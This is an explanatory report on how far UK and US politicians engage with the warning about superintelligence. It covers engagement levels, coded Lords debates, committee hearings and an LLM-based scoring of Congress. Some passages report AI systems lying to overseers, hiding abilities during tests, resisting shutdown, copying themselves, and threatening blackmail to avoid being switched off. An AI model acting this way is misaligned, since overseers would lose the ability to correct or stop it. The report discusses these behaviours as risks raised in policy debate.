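# How far politicians have engaged with superintelligence risk, and how to measure it

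## What it means for a warning to reach politicians

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though several companies are trying to. Since 2023, a growing group of AI researchers and campaigners has told governments that superintelligence could escape human control and kill everyone. By the end of 2026, presidents and prime ministers were answering questions about AI's dangers in public. It is harder to say how many politicians take the warning seriously, partly because "reaching" a politician can mean anything from sending them an email to getting a criminal law passed.

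### One warning, three messages

The warning is that companies are racing to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and nobody knows how to make sure such a system would do what its makers want. If it did not, it might copy itself, improve itself and resist being shut down, and people would no longer be able to direct, correct or stop it, which is what "loss of control" means. In the worst case everyone would die, so governments should prevent companies from building it. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, made nearly all of this argument in a few lines in PoliticsHome when he announced a bill to ban superintelligence in the UK.

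Experts disagree about the middle of that argument. The House of Lords Library, which briefs peers before debates, wrote for a January 2026 debate that experts agreed existing AI systems could not undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, this would become a significant risk. The Library also distinguished two ways to lose control. People might stop properly supervising systems that work too fast or too opaquely to follow, or that they have come to trust too much. Or a system might work against its overseers, for instance by lying to them or hiding its abilities during tests. Campaigners for a ban mostly have the second in mind.

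The warning contains three messages, and a politician can take one and leave the others:

1. *Power*: AI will soon be very powerful.
2. *Danger*: it could escape control and kill people on a vast scale.
3. *Restriction*: governments should restrict or ban its development.

Donald Trump fully accepts the message that AI will be powerful but largely rejects the message that it is dangerous. On 29 September 2026 he said that AI "will be bigger than the industrial revolution" and, in the same sentence, promised never to stifle it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Two weeks earlier he had granted that some regulation was necessary, without saying what, but attributed the warnings to "negative forces" who bring up "things that won't happen", as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*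 (2026). He also wants the US government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "it's not artificial", as quoted in Mint's *Trump's AI game plan*. Simply counting how often politicians use the term would therefore wrongly class him as someone who accepts the warning.

Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, went further on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He was quoting the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and called itself "highly uncertain" on the point, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on rules, but in September his government refused to back Sobel's ban, which it did not think was the "right approach",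 as Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

People can accept the danger and still oppose a ban for reasons other than timidity. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts the danger and has argued for laws to slow development down, but he calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* put his view beside that of Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, who wants a ban. The two men agree on much of the problem but disagree about whether a ban could work and what its downsides would be.

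People can also want restrictions for reasons unrelated to extinction. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes wrote that about 45 local measures on data centres were on US ballots in November 2026, and that voters passed about 33 restrictive ones, mainly because they were concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Landes also draws a distinction often lost in headlines between a temporary pause, a regulator and a permanent ban, since people who support one may not support the others.

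A few politicians doubt even that AI will become very powerful, or at least that it will do so soon. Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative, told the UK House of Lords in February 2026 that most experts expected artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks) between 2040 and 2045, "if at all" (Hansard, 2026).

The word "could" in the danger message is also compatible with very different probabilities. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces a UK minister's answer to the Lords in December 2025 that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI poses a species-ending risk within ten years above 10%, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Both Hubinger and someone who puts the chance at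 one in ten thousand could honestly give the minister's answer.

### Six levels of engagement

It helps to separate which message a politician has encountered from what they have done with it, which can be divided into six levels. The legislators in this table are invented.

| Level | What it takes | An invented legislator |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The warning has crossed the person's path | An MP opens a campaigner's email, reads two lines and deletes it |
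| Attention | The person chooses to spend time on it | A peer asks for a library briefing and reads it on the train |
| Understanding | The person can restate the argument accurately | A congresswoman explains to a colleague why developers might be unable to switch the system off; she thinks the argument is wrong |
| Endorsement | The person says that the warning is right | An MP tells his local paper that superintelligence could kill everyone |
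| Costly action | The person spends time, reputation or standing with the party on it | A senator sponsors a bill that her party's leaders have asked her to drop |
| Binding outcome | A law or decision obliges others to act | A peer's amendment becomes law, and a company has to cancel a training run |

The levels apply to each message separately. An MP might endorse the power message in every speech but have seen the case for a ban only in an email he deleted. The first five levels describe a person, but a binding outcome describes an action by a state, which no legislator can bring about alone.

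Politicians can skip levels. Suppose that a party whip (the colleague who manages the party's votes) texts an MP to vote for a clause limiting the training of AI models, and she does so without reading it. If the clause passes, she has helped to produce a binding outcome with no understanding and perhaps barely any exposure. This is an ordinary way to vote. Public Whip, a website that tracks how often MPs vote against their party, gives many of them, including Kemi Badenoch, a rebellion rate of 0.0%, and some of those who do rebel have rates such as 1.7% or 3.0%. Rebels can be punished severely. An MP who loses the whip is out of the party in Parliament and sits as an Independent.

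Governments can also skip levels. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, the same month that Trump dismissed the danger. The Korea Times quotes him as saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading".

The levels also differ in how easily outsiders can observe them. Public endorsements, votes and sponsorships leave a record. Exposure and attention mostly happen in inboxes and private meetings. Understanding is the hardest to observe, since an aide or a campaign group may have written a politician's fluent speech. How much a politician risks by acting depends on their position. A backbencher in a small opposition party risks almost nothing by signing a statement against government policy, while a minister who signed it would probably have to resign.

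### Who counts, and out of how many

The political and policy community includes many people who are not elected. Legislators debate and vote, but their staff read most of what arrives and decide what to show them. Ministers run departments and, in the UK, propose most of the laws that pass. Officials usually advise ministers in private, though Burnham's office published the letter dated 29 November that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him. Party leaders decide the position that the rest of the party votes for. A warning might therefore convince every adviser in a department without being mentioned in a debate, or be debated for an afternoon in the House of Lords without reaching anyone who drafts policy.

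A count such as "a hundred politicians" means little unless the reader knows the size of the group they were counted from. For legislators, at least, that total is known.

The House of Commons has 650 members, of whom 402 are Labour, 116 Conservative and 72 Liberal Democrat, according to UK Parliament's *State of the parties*. Only 639 of them vote. The Speaker and three deputies stay neutral, and the seven Sinn Féin members do not take their seats, as the Institute for Government explains. The House of Lords had 775 eligible members in June 2026, according to the party totals in UK Parliament's *Lords membership*. The US Congress has 535 voting members, 435 in the House of Representatives and 100 in the Senate.

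A hundred names would be 15% of the Commons, 13% of the Lords, 7% of the two Houses together or 19% of Congress. The choice of denominator can make a campaign's support look larger or smaller, and the right one depends on the claim. Support within the governing party matters much more than the overall percentage if the claim is about whether a ban could pass the Commons. If the claim is about how legislators respond to a briefing, the denominator is the number of legislators the campaigners approached, which perhaps only the campaigners know.

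The numerator and denominator must also come from the same time. The UK's remaining hereditary peers lost their seats when the parliamentary session ended on 29 April 2026, according to Full Fact's *Has the government removed hereditary peers from the House of Lords?* (2026). A list of supporters from January 2026 may therefore include people who have since left. In the United States, the Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and some of the 535 members will be different from January 2027.

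### Why politicians speak, and what gets onto the agenda

Most of the public evidence consists of statements by politicians, who have their own reasons for making them. The political scientist David Mayhew argued in *Congress* (1974) that members of Congress seek re-election by advertising their names, claiming credit for benefits, and taking positions. He defined position-taking as "the public enunciation of a judgmental statement" on anything that political actors might care about, and called the position taker "a speaker rather than a doer". Highton and Rocca's *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena* (2005) quotes his observation that "politicians often get rewarded for taking positions rather than achieving effects".

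Mayhew's examples apply well to the evidence on superintelligence. He counts both signing a petition and casting a recorded vote as taking a position, and he notes that members who vote the same way may give different reasons. Congressman Edward Roybal said he sometimes gave a patriotic speech in the afternoon and an anti-war speech to a different crowd later that day. A speech warning about superintelligence is therefore weaker evidence of a politician's concern when the audience is AI campaigners than when it is AI investors.

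Position-taking can still be sincere, and it can hurt a politician at the polls. House Republicans who signed an early petition for Barry Goldwater, the party's presidential candidate in 1964, lost noticeably more ground in that year's elections than Republicans who had not signed. Mayhew also thought that members in danger of losing their seats had good reason to gamble on new issues, and that in doing so they tested those issues for everyone else. An early supporter of a superintelligence ban might be gambling in this way, might believe in the ban, or both. Sponsoring a bill that has no chance of passing is hard to classify as either position-taking or costly action, because it uses up time and perhaps some goodwill but is also a very good way to make a statement.

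The theory fits some legislators better than others. Life peers never face voters, so they have no electoral motive, although they still have reputations and parties to think about. MPs depend on their parties more than members of Congress do, so a statement against the party line is more telling when it comes from an MP.

Many politicians can take positions on an issue without it coming up for decision. John Kingdon, another political scientist, defined the agenda as "the list of subjects or problems" to which officials are paying serious attention at a given time (quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting*). The list is short because attention is scarce. Kingdon called the items on which a government is about to decide the "decision agenda". Many issues on the agenda never get that far, and *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) lists why some ideas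 reach the agenda but are not adopted as one of the basic puzzles of policymaking.

Kingdon's explanation of how items reach the decision agenda, which Mallinson (2024) summarises in a university lecture, has three "streams" that flow more or less independently. In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem. In the second, specialists develop solutions, often before anyone has asked for them. The third is politics, which includes elections, parties and the public mood. An item moves onto the decision agenda when the streams join, usually during a brief "window of opportunity". Convincing a minister that superintelligence is dangerous contributes only to the first stream. The minister may still do nothing without a workable proposal and a political moment in which leaders gain from acting on it.

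### The procedure behind the evidence

A *question for short debate* lets a member of the House of Lords put a question to the government. Other peers speak for a limited time and a minister replies, but nobody votes. On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath used one to ask about an international moratorium on superintelligence, and he thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, for its support (Hansard, 2026). Lord Fairfax of Cameron had opened another on 8 January, about keeping advanced AI "safe and controllable" (Hansard, 2026), in the Grand Committee, which sits outside the main chamber. These debates do not change the law, but they show that some peers are paying attention, and they oblige a minister to state the government's view.

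At a *committee hearing*, a small group of legislators questions ministers, officials or outside witnesses. Committees can embarrass a government and press it for answers. The Commons committee on science and technology cannot order a change of policy, but its chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, wrote to the government in September 2026 about possible conflicts of interest involving Anthropic and said she would publish both her letter and the reply.

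An *amendment* changes the text of a bill and may go to a vote. The Lords can pass one against the government's wishes, as they did by 265 votes to 247 on 9 July 2025, on a bill about their own membership. Conservatives cast 246 of the 265 votes, according to UK Parliament's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill* (2025), so the result reflects party discipline more than 265 separate judgements. The Commons can remove such an amendment.

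A *private member's bill* is a UK bill introduced by a member who is not a minister. The government controls most of the time in the Commons, so few of these bills become law without its help, and Sobel's bill does not have that help. In the US Congress, any member can introduce a bill, which is then sent to a committee (*referral*). Most bills get no further. The bill to ban superintelligence from Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders was in committee in both chambers after the November elections. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders plans to reintroduce his in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

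### Four questions for any piece of evidence

The same four questions apply to a speech, a signature, a survey answer or a law.

Whether a warning has reached politicians depends on which warning is meant. The Center for AI Safety describes a 2023 open letter as acknowledging that AI poses a risk of extinction, and a 2025 letter as calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Signing the first letter is no evidence that a person supports the prohibition.

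**Which level?** A speech is usually an endorsement at most. A vote may be less than that, if the party ordered it.

Anyone reporting how many politicians a warning has reached should name the group they were counted from, such as all 650 MPs, the members of one party or the people who agreed to a meeting, and explain why that group is the right one.

Whether a warning has reached a politician can depend on the date. When the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey raised AI safety in the Commons in September 2026, Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security and might also help keep people safer. By the end of November, he had told a committee that AI might escape human control.

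## Parliamentary debates and committee hearings

Between 8 January and 3 February 2026, the House of Lords discussed superintelligence or losing control of AI on four days. On two of those days a peer opened a short debate, and on the other two a peer put a question to a minister and others asked follow-up questions. Leaving out the ministers who replied, 25 peers took part, eight of them on more than one day, which makes 35 appearances if each peer is counted once per day. Lord Clement-Jones, who speaks on technology for the Liberal Democrats, took part on all four days.

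Twenty-five peers would be about 3% of the 775 who were eligible to sit in June 2026. The figure depends on which sittings one includes. A looser rule would add everyone who joined the exchange on 22 January, when Lord Pitkeathley asked how the government would prepare the UK for "rapidly advancing artificial intelligence", according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that reproduces the official record. A bigger problem is that the 25 peers said very different things.

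### From extinction to government contracts

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the debate of 8 January by calling superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity. He asked the government to say publicly that it threatens extinction, to prevent anyone from developing it in the UK, and to champion an international ban. Eleven other peers spoke before the minister (Parallel Parliament, 2026), but only Lord Goldsmith explicitly repeated the call for a ban. Baroness Cass presumably favours one too, since she said she agreed with almost everything Fairfax had said, though she thought his five-year window for action might be too optimistic.

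A count of peers who took part in the debate on superintelligence would include some who focused on other issues. Baroness Kidron was worried about the state's dependence on American technology companies, and argued that AI would evade control because people had built systems for which nobody was responsible. Baroness Bennett, a Green, doubted that large language models would ever reach human-level intelligence, and spent most of her time on a blackout in Berlin and what power cuts would do to services that rely on AI. Lord Colgrain's main complaint was that businesses did not know which rules to expect.

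Lord Leong replied that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models and that the government preferred to regulate most AI at the point of use, meaning in the hospital, bank or school that uses it. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave the developers of general AI a free pass. Leong said that ministers were still deciding at which level to regulate, and that he personally doubted that one bill could cover everything.

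On 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had to regulate the development of superintelligence. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister, Baroness Lloyd, answered that people still disagreed about what superintelligence meant and whether anyone could achieve it. Clement-Jones reminded her that Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation of the companies building the most powerful models, and that 18 months later the government had not even published a consultation. Lloyd replied that the government did not speculate about future legislation.

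The exchange of 3 February shows how a claim can change when one politician repeats another's. Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive. The minister, Leong, said that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Berger then thanked him for indicating that superintelligence "is expected to emerge over the course of the next couple of years", though he had not said this. She was clearly engaged with the subject, and went on to ask for independent testing of models before and after release. But someone who coded only her words would wrongly record that the minister had made a firm forecast.

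Seven peers asked questions that day, most of them having little to do with extinction. Parallel Parliament (2026) records Lord Ranger asking how small British AI firms could win government contracts, Baroness Ritchie asking about jobs, and Clement-Jones asking when the UK would ratify a treaty on AI and human rights. Viscount Colville came closer to the subject when he asked whether the UK might copy a Californian requirement that developers publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a model. In reply, Leong described the government's plans for investment and skills.

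### The debate of 29 January, speaker by speaker

In his second attempt, three days after the first, Hunt asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. Ten peers spoke before Lloyd replied. Hunt spoke for about eight minutes, and the other nine had an advisory limit of four minutes each. This is the best of the four debates to code, because the question was narrow enough for speakers to be for or against a moratorium.

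The table below follows three rules. A speaker counts as addressing the danger message if they say that people might lose control of AI or that AI might cause a catastrophe for humanity. A speaker counts as explaining the danger if they give a reason why people might be unable to stay in control. Quoting an expert who says this might happen is not enough. Support for a moratorium means support for one now, whatever the speaker thinks of regulation in general. The table omits the power message because all ten speakers treated AI as very powerful or likely to become so, although Lord Patel thought the timelines were long.

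| Speaker | Party or group | Danger? | Explains it? | Moratorium? | Also asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Hunt | Labour | Yes | No | Yes | Safeguards agreed with other countries |
| Baroness Neville-Jones | Conservative | Yes | No | Desirable, but impossible for now | Company reporting and audits |
| Lord Strasburger | Liberal Democrat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding international regulation |
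| Lord Tarassenko | Crossbench (no party) | Unclear | No | No | An ethics commission; a consultation on compulsory testing |
| Bishop of Hereford | Bishops | Yes | Yes | Yes | A way to shut systems down safely |
| Lord Stevenson | Labour | No | No | No | Stronger regulators |
| Baroness Foster | Non-affiliated | Yes | No | Yes | Recognition of extinction risk as a security priority |
| Lord Patel | Crossbench | Yes | No | No | Measured regulation alongside other countries |
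| Lord Clement-Jones | Liberal Democrat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding rules for developers |
| Lord Markham | Conservative | Yes | No | No | Monitoring and kill switches |

Eight of the ten speakers addressed the danger, and three explained it. Five supported a moratorium: both Liberal Democrats, one of the two Labour peers, the bishop and the non-affiliated peer. Neither crossbencher did. Four speakers opposed it, and Neville-Jones would have liked one but saw no chance of it while Trump was president.

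The ten speakers made up 1.3% of a House of 775, and the five supporters 0.6%. The true shares were probably slightly smaller, because the hereditary peers still had their seats in January. Nearly all the Lords said nothing for or against a moratorium, so we can't infer that 99% of them oppose one.

Some of these codes could be different. In Parallel Parliament (2026), Clement-Jones does not directly ask for a moratorium, but he said he had joined the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international appeal that includes a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Markham objected to a "one-sided" moratorium, which was not what Hunt had asked about, so he might accept one that bound everyone if he thought it achievable. A stricter reading would exclude Clement-Jones and reduce the total from five to four, while a more generous one would include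 Markham and raise it to six. Making both changes would leave the total at five but change who is in it.

It is harder to distinguish explaining the risk from naming it. Strasburger gave the fullest explanation, saying that a system might learn that resources, influence and protection from shutdown help it to reach its goals, whatever those are. Clement-Jones said that developers cannot interpret how their systems work, and that a regulator cannot control something more intelligent than itself. The bishop, more briefly, contrasted intelligence with wisdom and love, and said that experimental systems had threatened blackmail to avoid being switched off. Markham mentioned AI "pursuing different objectives from our own", which another coder might reasonably count as an explanation.

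A four-minute speech is also too short to show everything a speaker understands. On 8 January Foster had explained that developers grow modern AI systems rather than build them piece by piece, and so do not understand what they have made. She did not repeat this on 29 January, so the table records a "no" for her. Coding one speech therefore gives only a minimum estimate of a politician's understanding. It also does not show how much of the speech somebody else supplied.

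The speakers' reasons are more informative than the totals. Most of the opposition was about whether a moratorium could work. Tarassenko concluded after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that it would be unenforceable. Markham said that North Korea or al-Qaeda might build superintelligence first while the West held back. Patel agreed that a system able to improve itself would be the greatest danger, but he did not want to lose AI's help with disease, energy and climate change. Only Stevenson opposed the idea on principle, saying that inquiry and discovery were part of human nature and that governments should not suppress them.

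Supporters answered with precedents. Hunt pointed to the nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and argued that no country, including China and the United States, has an interest in losing control of its own weapons. Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and began during the Cold War. He was wrong that every country signed it within two years, since universal ratification took until 2009. These examples show that rivals can agree to give something up, but they do less to answer Markham's worry that some groups would ignore an agreement or sign it and cheat.

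How easy it would be to cheat on a moratorium depends on hardware, which the Lords never debated fully. On 29 January Markham said that superintelligence would need fewer resources than nuclear weapons and be much easier to hide. Three weeks earlier Goldsmith had said nearly the opposite, arguing that the most advanced systems depend on chips from a scarce supply of specialised machines, and that those chips sit in massive data centres that governments could monitor. If Goldsmith is right, a moratorium looks far more enforceable than Markham and Tarassenko assumed. But Goldsmith did not speak on 29 January, and nobody put his argument to them.

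Lloyd replied that AI should remain "secure and controllable", that the AI Security Institute was tracking capabilities that might help a system evade human control, and that the government was ready to take further action but could not speculate about legislation. She ended by arguing that the UK would be safest if it were competitive in AI. She did not use the words "moratorium" or "superintelligence". Of the three messages, she embraced power, acknowledged danger as a subject for research, and did not answer Hunt's question about restriction.

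Ministers kept to this line for months, although peers questioned them about it several times in Lords debates. When an MP asked in May whether existential risk called for enforceable international standards instead of voluntary commitments, the minister began by citing the rules that already apply at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief, another site that reproduces debates. In a short debate on 4 June, Lord Holmes, a Conservative, pressed for a single AI bill covering every sector (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In July the government was still telling peers that it would legislate where it needed to and preferred rules specific to each context (Parallel Parliament).

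By December the answer had shifted a little. At Prime Minister's Questions, Ed Davey asked Burnham to lead efforts towards a global pause on superintelligence. Burnham said that ministers would begin the conversation on AI at the G20 summit in Miami, as Lynch reported in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*. This was a commitment to discuss AI, which was less than Davey had asked for.

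### Was Ben Lake's debate the first?

On 19 November 2026 Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who co-sponsored Sobel's bill, led a debate in the House of Commons chamber on the risks of advanced AI. It was a backbench business debate, which means a committee of backbenchers chose the subject. Lake wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems and restrictions on what he called "runaway machine intelligence". He also wanted the UK to pursue international rules when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027.

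Carmarthenshire News Online's *Ben Lake MP Spearheaded First Commons Debate on Regulating Advanced AI* (2026) and Davies's *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (2026) both say in their headlines that the debate was the first of its kind in the Commons. The two articles are not independent confirmations, because they share whole paragraphs, and both probably copied a press release. Despite its past-tense headline, the first describes what Lake "is expected to say in his speech later today". Lake himself claimed only that it was the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons *chamber*.

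The narrower wording matters because MPs had already debated AI safety on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a second debating room where they cannot vote. Lake spoke in that debate too, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025). Iqbal Mohamed, the MP who had secured it, warned that if governments regulated too late they might have no chance of regaining control of AI (Westminster Brief). He was delivering the danger message in a formal Commons debate eleven months before the supposed first. Mohamed and his colleagues also discussed chatbots that give harmful advice to people with eating disorders (Parallel Parliament, 2025), so the debate's title, "AI safety", covered much more than superintelligence.

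Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, announced a debate for the evening of 26 October with much the same demands. If MPs held it in the chamber, the November debate was not Lake's first on the subject. The Lords had already discussed the development of advanced AI and its risks on 24 July 2023 (UK Parliament, *Lords debates development of advanced artificial intelligence*, 2023).

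Describing a debate as the "first in the chamber" gives some evidence of engagement, since the chamber is more prominent than Westminster Hall. But the number of MPs who attended, their parties, and what they asked the minister to do would be much better evidence of how far the Commons had engaged than where the debate was held.

### Hearings and their witnesses

Committee hearings have a bias that debates lack, because the committee picks the witnesses. When the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws its members from both Houses, took evidence on AI, it invited Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone could control superintelligence. He told the members that they had a very hard job separating everyday problems such as privacy and unemployment from the existential risks of future AI. A search of the transcript for "existential risk" would therefore find the phrase,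 but spoken by a witness rather than a politician. The invitation is evidence that someone on the committee or its staff thought the subject deserved time, but any stronger evidence has to come from the members' questions.

The same applies in Washington. On 25 June 2025 the House select committee on China heard from Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Beall warned about superintelligence, and two members, Jill Tokuda (Democrat, Hawaii) and Dusty Johnson (Republican, South Dakota), asked about the danger. The committee exists to examine rivalry with China, so a question about losing control went somewhat beyond its usual concerns, but Beall had just raised the subject. Their questions are good evidence of attention, and of interest in both parties, but weak evidence about the other members of the committee and weaker still about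 Congress as a whole.

### Why members take part, and whether speeches are cheap

The political scientist Richard Hall asked in *Participation in Congress* (1996) why members of the US House work hard on some bills and ignore others. Members have limited time, so most do very little on most bills, even in their own committees. Hall argued that they get involved when a bill matters to their constituents, to their own policy interests or to a president whose agenda they want to advance, and when they have the staff and expertise to contribute without too much effort. Participation shows how much a member cares about a bill, which a vote for or against it does not.

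Hall's second motive fits peers well, although the first does not apply because they have no constituents. Ranger, who asked about contracts for small AI firms, had co-founded an association of such firms. Fairfax said that the book *The Silicon Idol* had given him a lifelong interest in the subject, and that he had spoken about it in the Lords in his twenties. Party duty explains more of the activity. Clement-Jones and the two Conservative spokesmen on technology, Markham and Viscount Camrose, made eight of the 35 contributions, and would have had to speak whatever they thought. Clement-Jones also declared an interest as a paid consultant on AI policy to a law firm.

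Hall mostly studied people who drafted amendments and bargained over them, which can take weeks. Speaking in a short debate takes far less time. The House of Lords Library estimated that its briefing for the 8 January debate would take 15 minutes to read, and the debate lasted 52 minutes. A peer could therefore read the briefing, speak and hear the minister in a little over an hour, or less if a campaigner had supplied the speech.

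Four of the 25 speakers acknowledged help from the campaign group ControlAI. Fairfax thanked it for its support in preparing his speech, Hunt and Foster thanked it for its support, and Ritchie credited its briefings. Clement-Jones said ControlAI's UK campaign already had more than 100 parliamentary backers, and Goldsmith said on 8 January that many of the people who had called for a prohibition were in the room. Some speakers were probably there because ControlAI had already persuaded them, so the share of speakers who supported a ban is a poor guide to the share of all peers who would.

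The speeches also share a lot of material. Goldsmith and Clement-Jones both cited a remark by the head of Anthropic that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work. Goldsmith, the bishop and Markham all mentioned blackmail by AI systems. When Cass spoke on 8 January, she said she could discard several of her prepared quotations because other peers had already used them. Campaign briefings could explain this overlap, but so could speakers reading the same newspapers. Material unlikely to appear in a briefing, such as the bishop's argument from Thomas Aquinas, is better evidence that a speaker has thought about the subject.

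Speeches can still be informative, even though the objection is largely right that making one demands little of a politician. If backing a moratorium had demanded nothing of these peers, the easiest course on 29 January would have been to congratulate Hunt and agree with him. Half of the speakers instead explained why they would not endorse a moratorium, although the debate's sponsor had a campaign group's support and most of these speakers accepted that the danger was serious. Peers who had merely lent the campaign their names would have had no reason to do that.

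It also matters whom a speech might annoy. Hunt, Berger and Ritchie sit on the government's side, and all three pressed its ministers for rules it had not produced. They risked only a mild rebuke, since peers keep their seats for life and there was no vote. Still, Hunt raised the issue again within three days of an unsatisfactory answer.

Politicians can also pick up ideas from one another in debates. On 8 January, and again on 26 January, Baroness Harding suggested that the government copy the Warnock committee, which in the early 1980s worked out ethical limits for research on human embryos before scientists could reach them. On 29 January Hunt cited her proposal and Tarassenko supported it. On 3 February Tarassenko asked Leong to set up a commission or working group of experts on progress towards superintelligence, and Leong replied by describing the tests that the AI Security Institute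 already runs. Clement-Jones pointed out that a Lords committee had recommended the Warnock approach eight years before.

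## Scoring every member of a legislature by public statements

Debates and hearings attract politicians who already care about the subject, along with those whose party expects them to speak. A researcher can avoid this selection bias by starting from the full list of members and scoring whatever each has said in public about AI, while keeping those who have said nothing in the count. This would once have taken a team of assistants months of reading, but language models can now do most of it for a few hundred dollars.

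### Scoring Congress with language models

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post by zroe1 on the forum LessWrong, applied this method to the US Congress. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, searched the web for each member's statements on AI and wrote notes on them. GPT-4o, an older model from OpenAI, then scored each member on how "AGI-pilled" they were (slang for convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything), how much they worried about existential risk, and how far competition with China drove their views. Finally, zroe1 plotted the scores against an ideology measure from GovTrack, a website that places members from left to right based on whose bills they co-sponsor.

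Under the scoring instructions, members scored 0 on China if they did not mention it, 50 if it was one motive among several, and 100 if it was the only one. On existential risk, the highest scores were for people who think AI endangers humanity, "not just the US", so fear of a Chinese victory was not supposed to count.

When asked for a score, a language model assigns a probability to each possible score. The script averaged these scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gave a 60% probability to a score of 90 and 40% to a score of 30, the member got 66. This removes some of the randomness, but doesn't correct for a model that consistently misreads what politicians mean.

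One reader commented that models have historically been bad at giving scores on a range. The author accepted that the scores were noisy, but thought there was "much more signal than noise". *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) lends some support to the reader's point. It found that language models can rank political parties on an issue but cannot place them on a scale. If the same is true of individual politicians, it is safer to claim that one member is more worried than another than to count the members above a given score.

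The author checked every quotation in the post and many others, found at least one minor mistake, and spot-checked the scores. A reader suggested having fresh copies of the model verify the results, and the author agreed this would be good.

The post appeared on 16 January 2026, according to *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* (2026), a podcast that reads such posts aloud. The searches must have run before then but after late September 2025, when Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. Some of the statements are much older. For example, the evidence on Dan Crenshaw, a Republican from Texas, is a podcast he recorded in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone.

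### Who is on the list

The author found "roughly 20" AGI-pilled members of Congress. The published list has 21 names: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders. It describes 14 as having at least some concern for safety and the other seven as worried mainly or only about losing to China. For eight of the 14, the safety label has no qualifier such as "somewhat" or "maybe". Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, which leaves 384 if all 535 seats were filled.

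| Group | Members | Share of all 535 | Share of the 384 with quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list | 21 | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| Some concern for safety | 14 | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Concern for safety, no qualification | 8 | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Mainly worried about China | 7 | 1.3% | 1.8% |

The larger denominator is right for measuring how many members of Congress have publicly taken AGI seriously, because members who have said nothing have not done so. The smaller one covers only members who talk about AI. Applying the 5.5% to all of Congress would assume that the silent members are as interested as the others, which seems unlikely.

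Whether a member counts as silent also depends on who is searching. Around the middle of 2026, the journalist Anusha Mathur tried to classify every member's attitude to AI by hand for NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*. She found enough material on only 256 of them (her party totals add up to 255), 128 fewer than Claude did, even though members had had several more months to talk about AI. She may have wanted better evidence before putting a member in a category.

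Seven of the 21 are senators and 14 are representatives, which is 7% of the Senate and 3% of the House. Senators may be more interested, but they also have bigger staffs and get quoted more.

The labels are debatable. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, counts as worried about safety, but the quotation beside his name is "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", which doesn't mention losing control. Bruce Westerman, a Republican from Arkansas, counts as mainly worried about the race, although he said that humankind might have been better off not discovering AI. In his quotation, Eric Burlison says only that AI will probably be one of the century's most consequential technologies, and many people who have never thought about AGI would agree.

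A stricter coder might therefore count only members who say that AI could escape control or threaten humanity. On the evidence in the post, this would also give about eight names: Sanders, Bill Foster, Brad Sherman, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, Ted Lieu, Don Beyer, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Jill Tokuda. Six of them are also among the eight with an unqualified safety label, but Beyer and Tokuda replace Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

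Some of the eight seem to understand the argument as well as endorse it. Foster, a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s, pointed out that many strategies that evolved in living organisms are deceptive, and said the same might apply to AI. Beyer, who is taking a master's degree in machine learning, said that even a one in a thousand chance of extinction would be worth attention. The author concluded from Foster, Beyer and Lieu, who has a computer science degree, that those who know the technology fear it. Supporting that conclusion would require also counting the technically trained members who are not worried.

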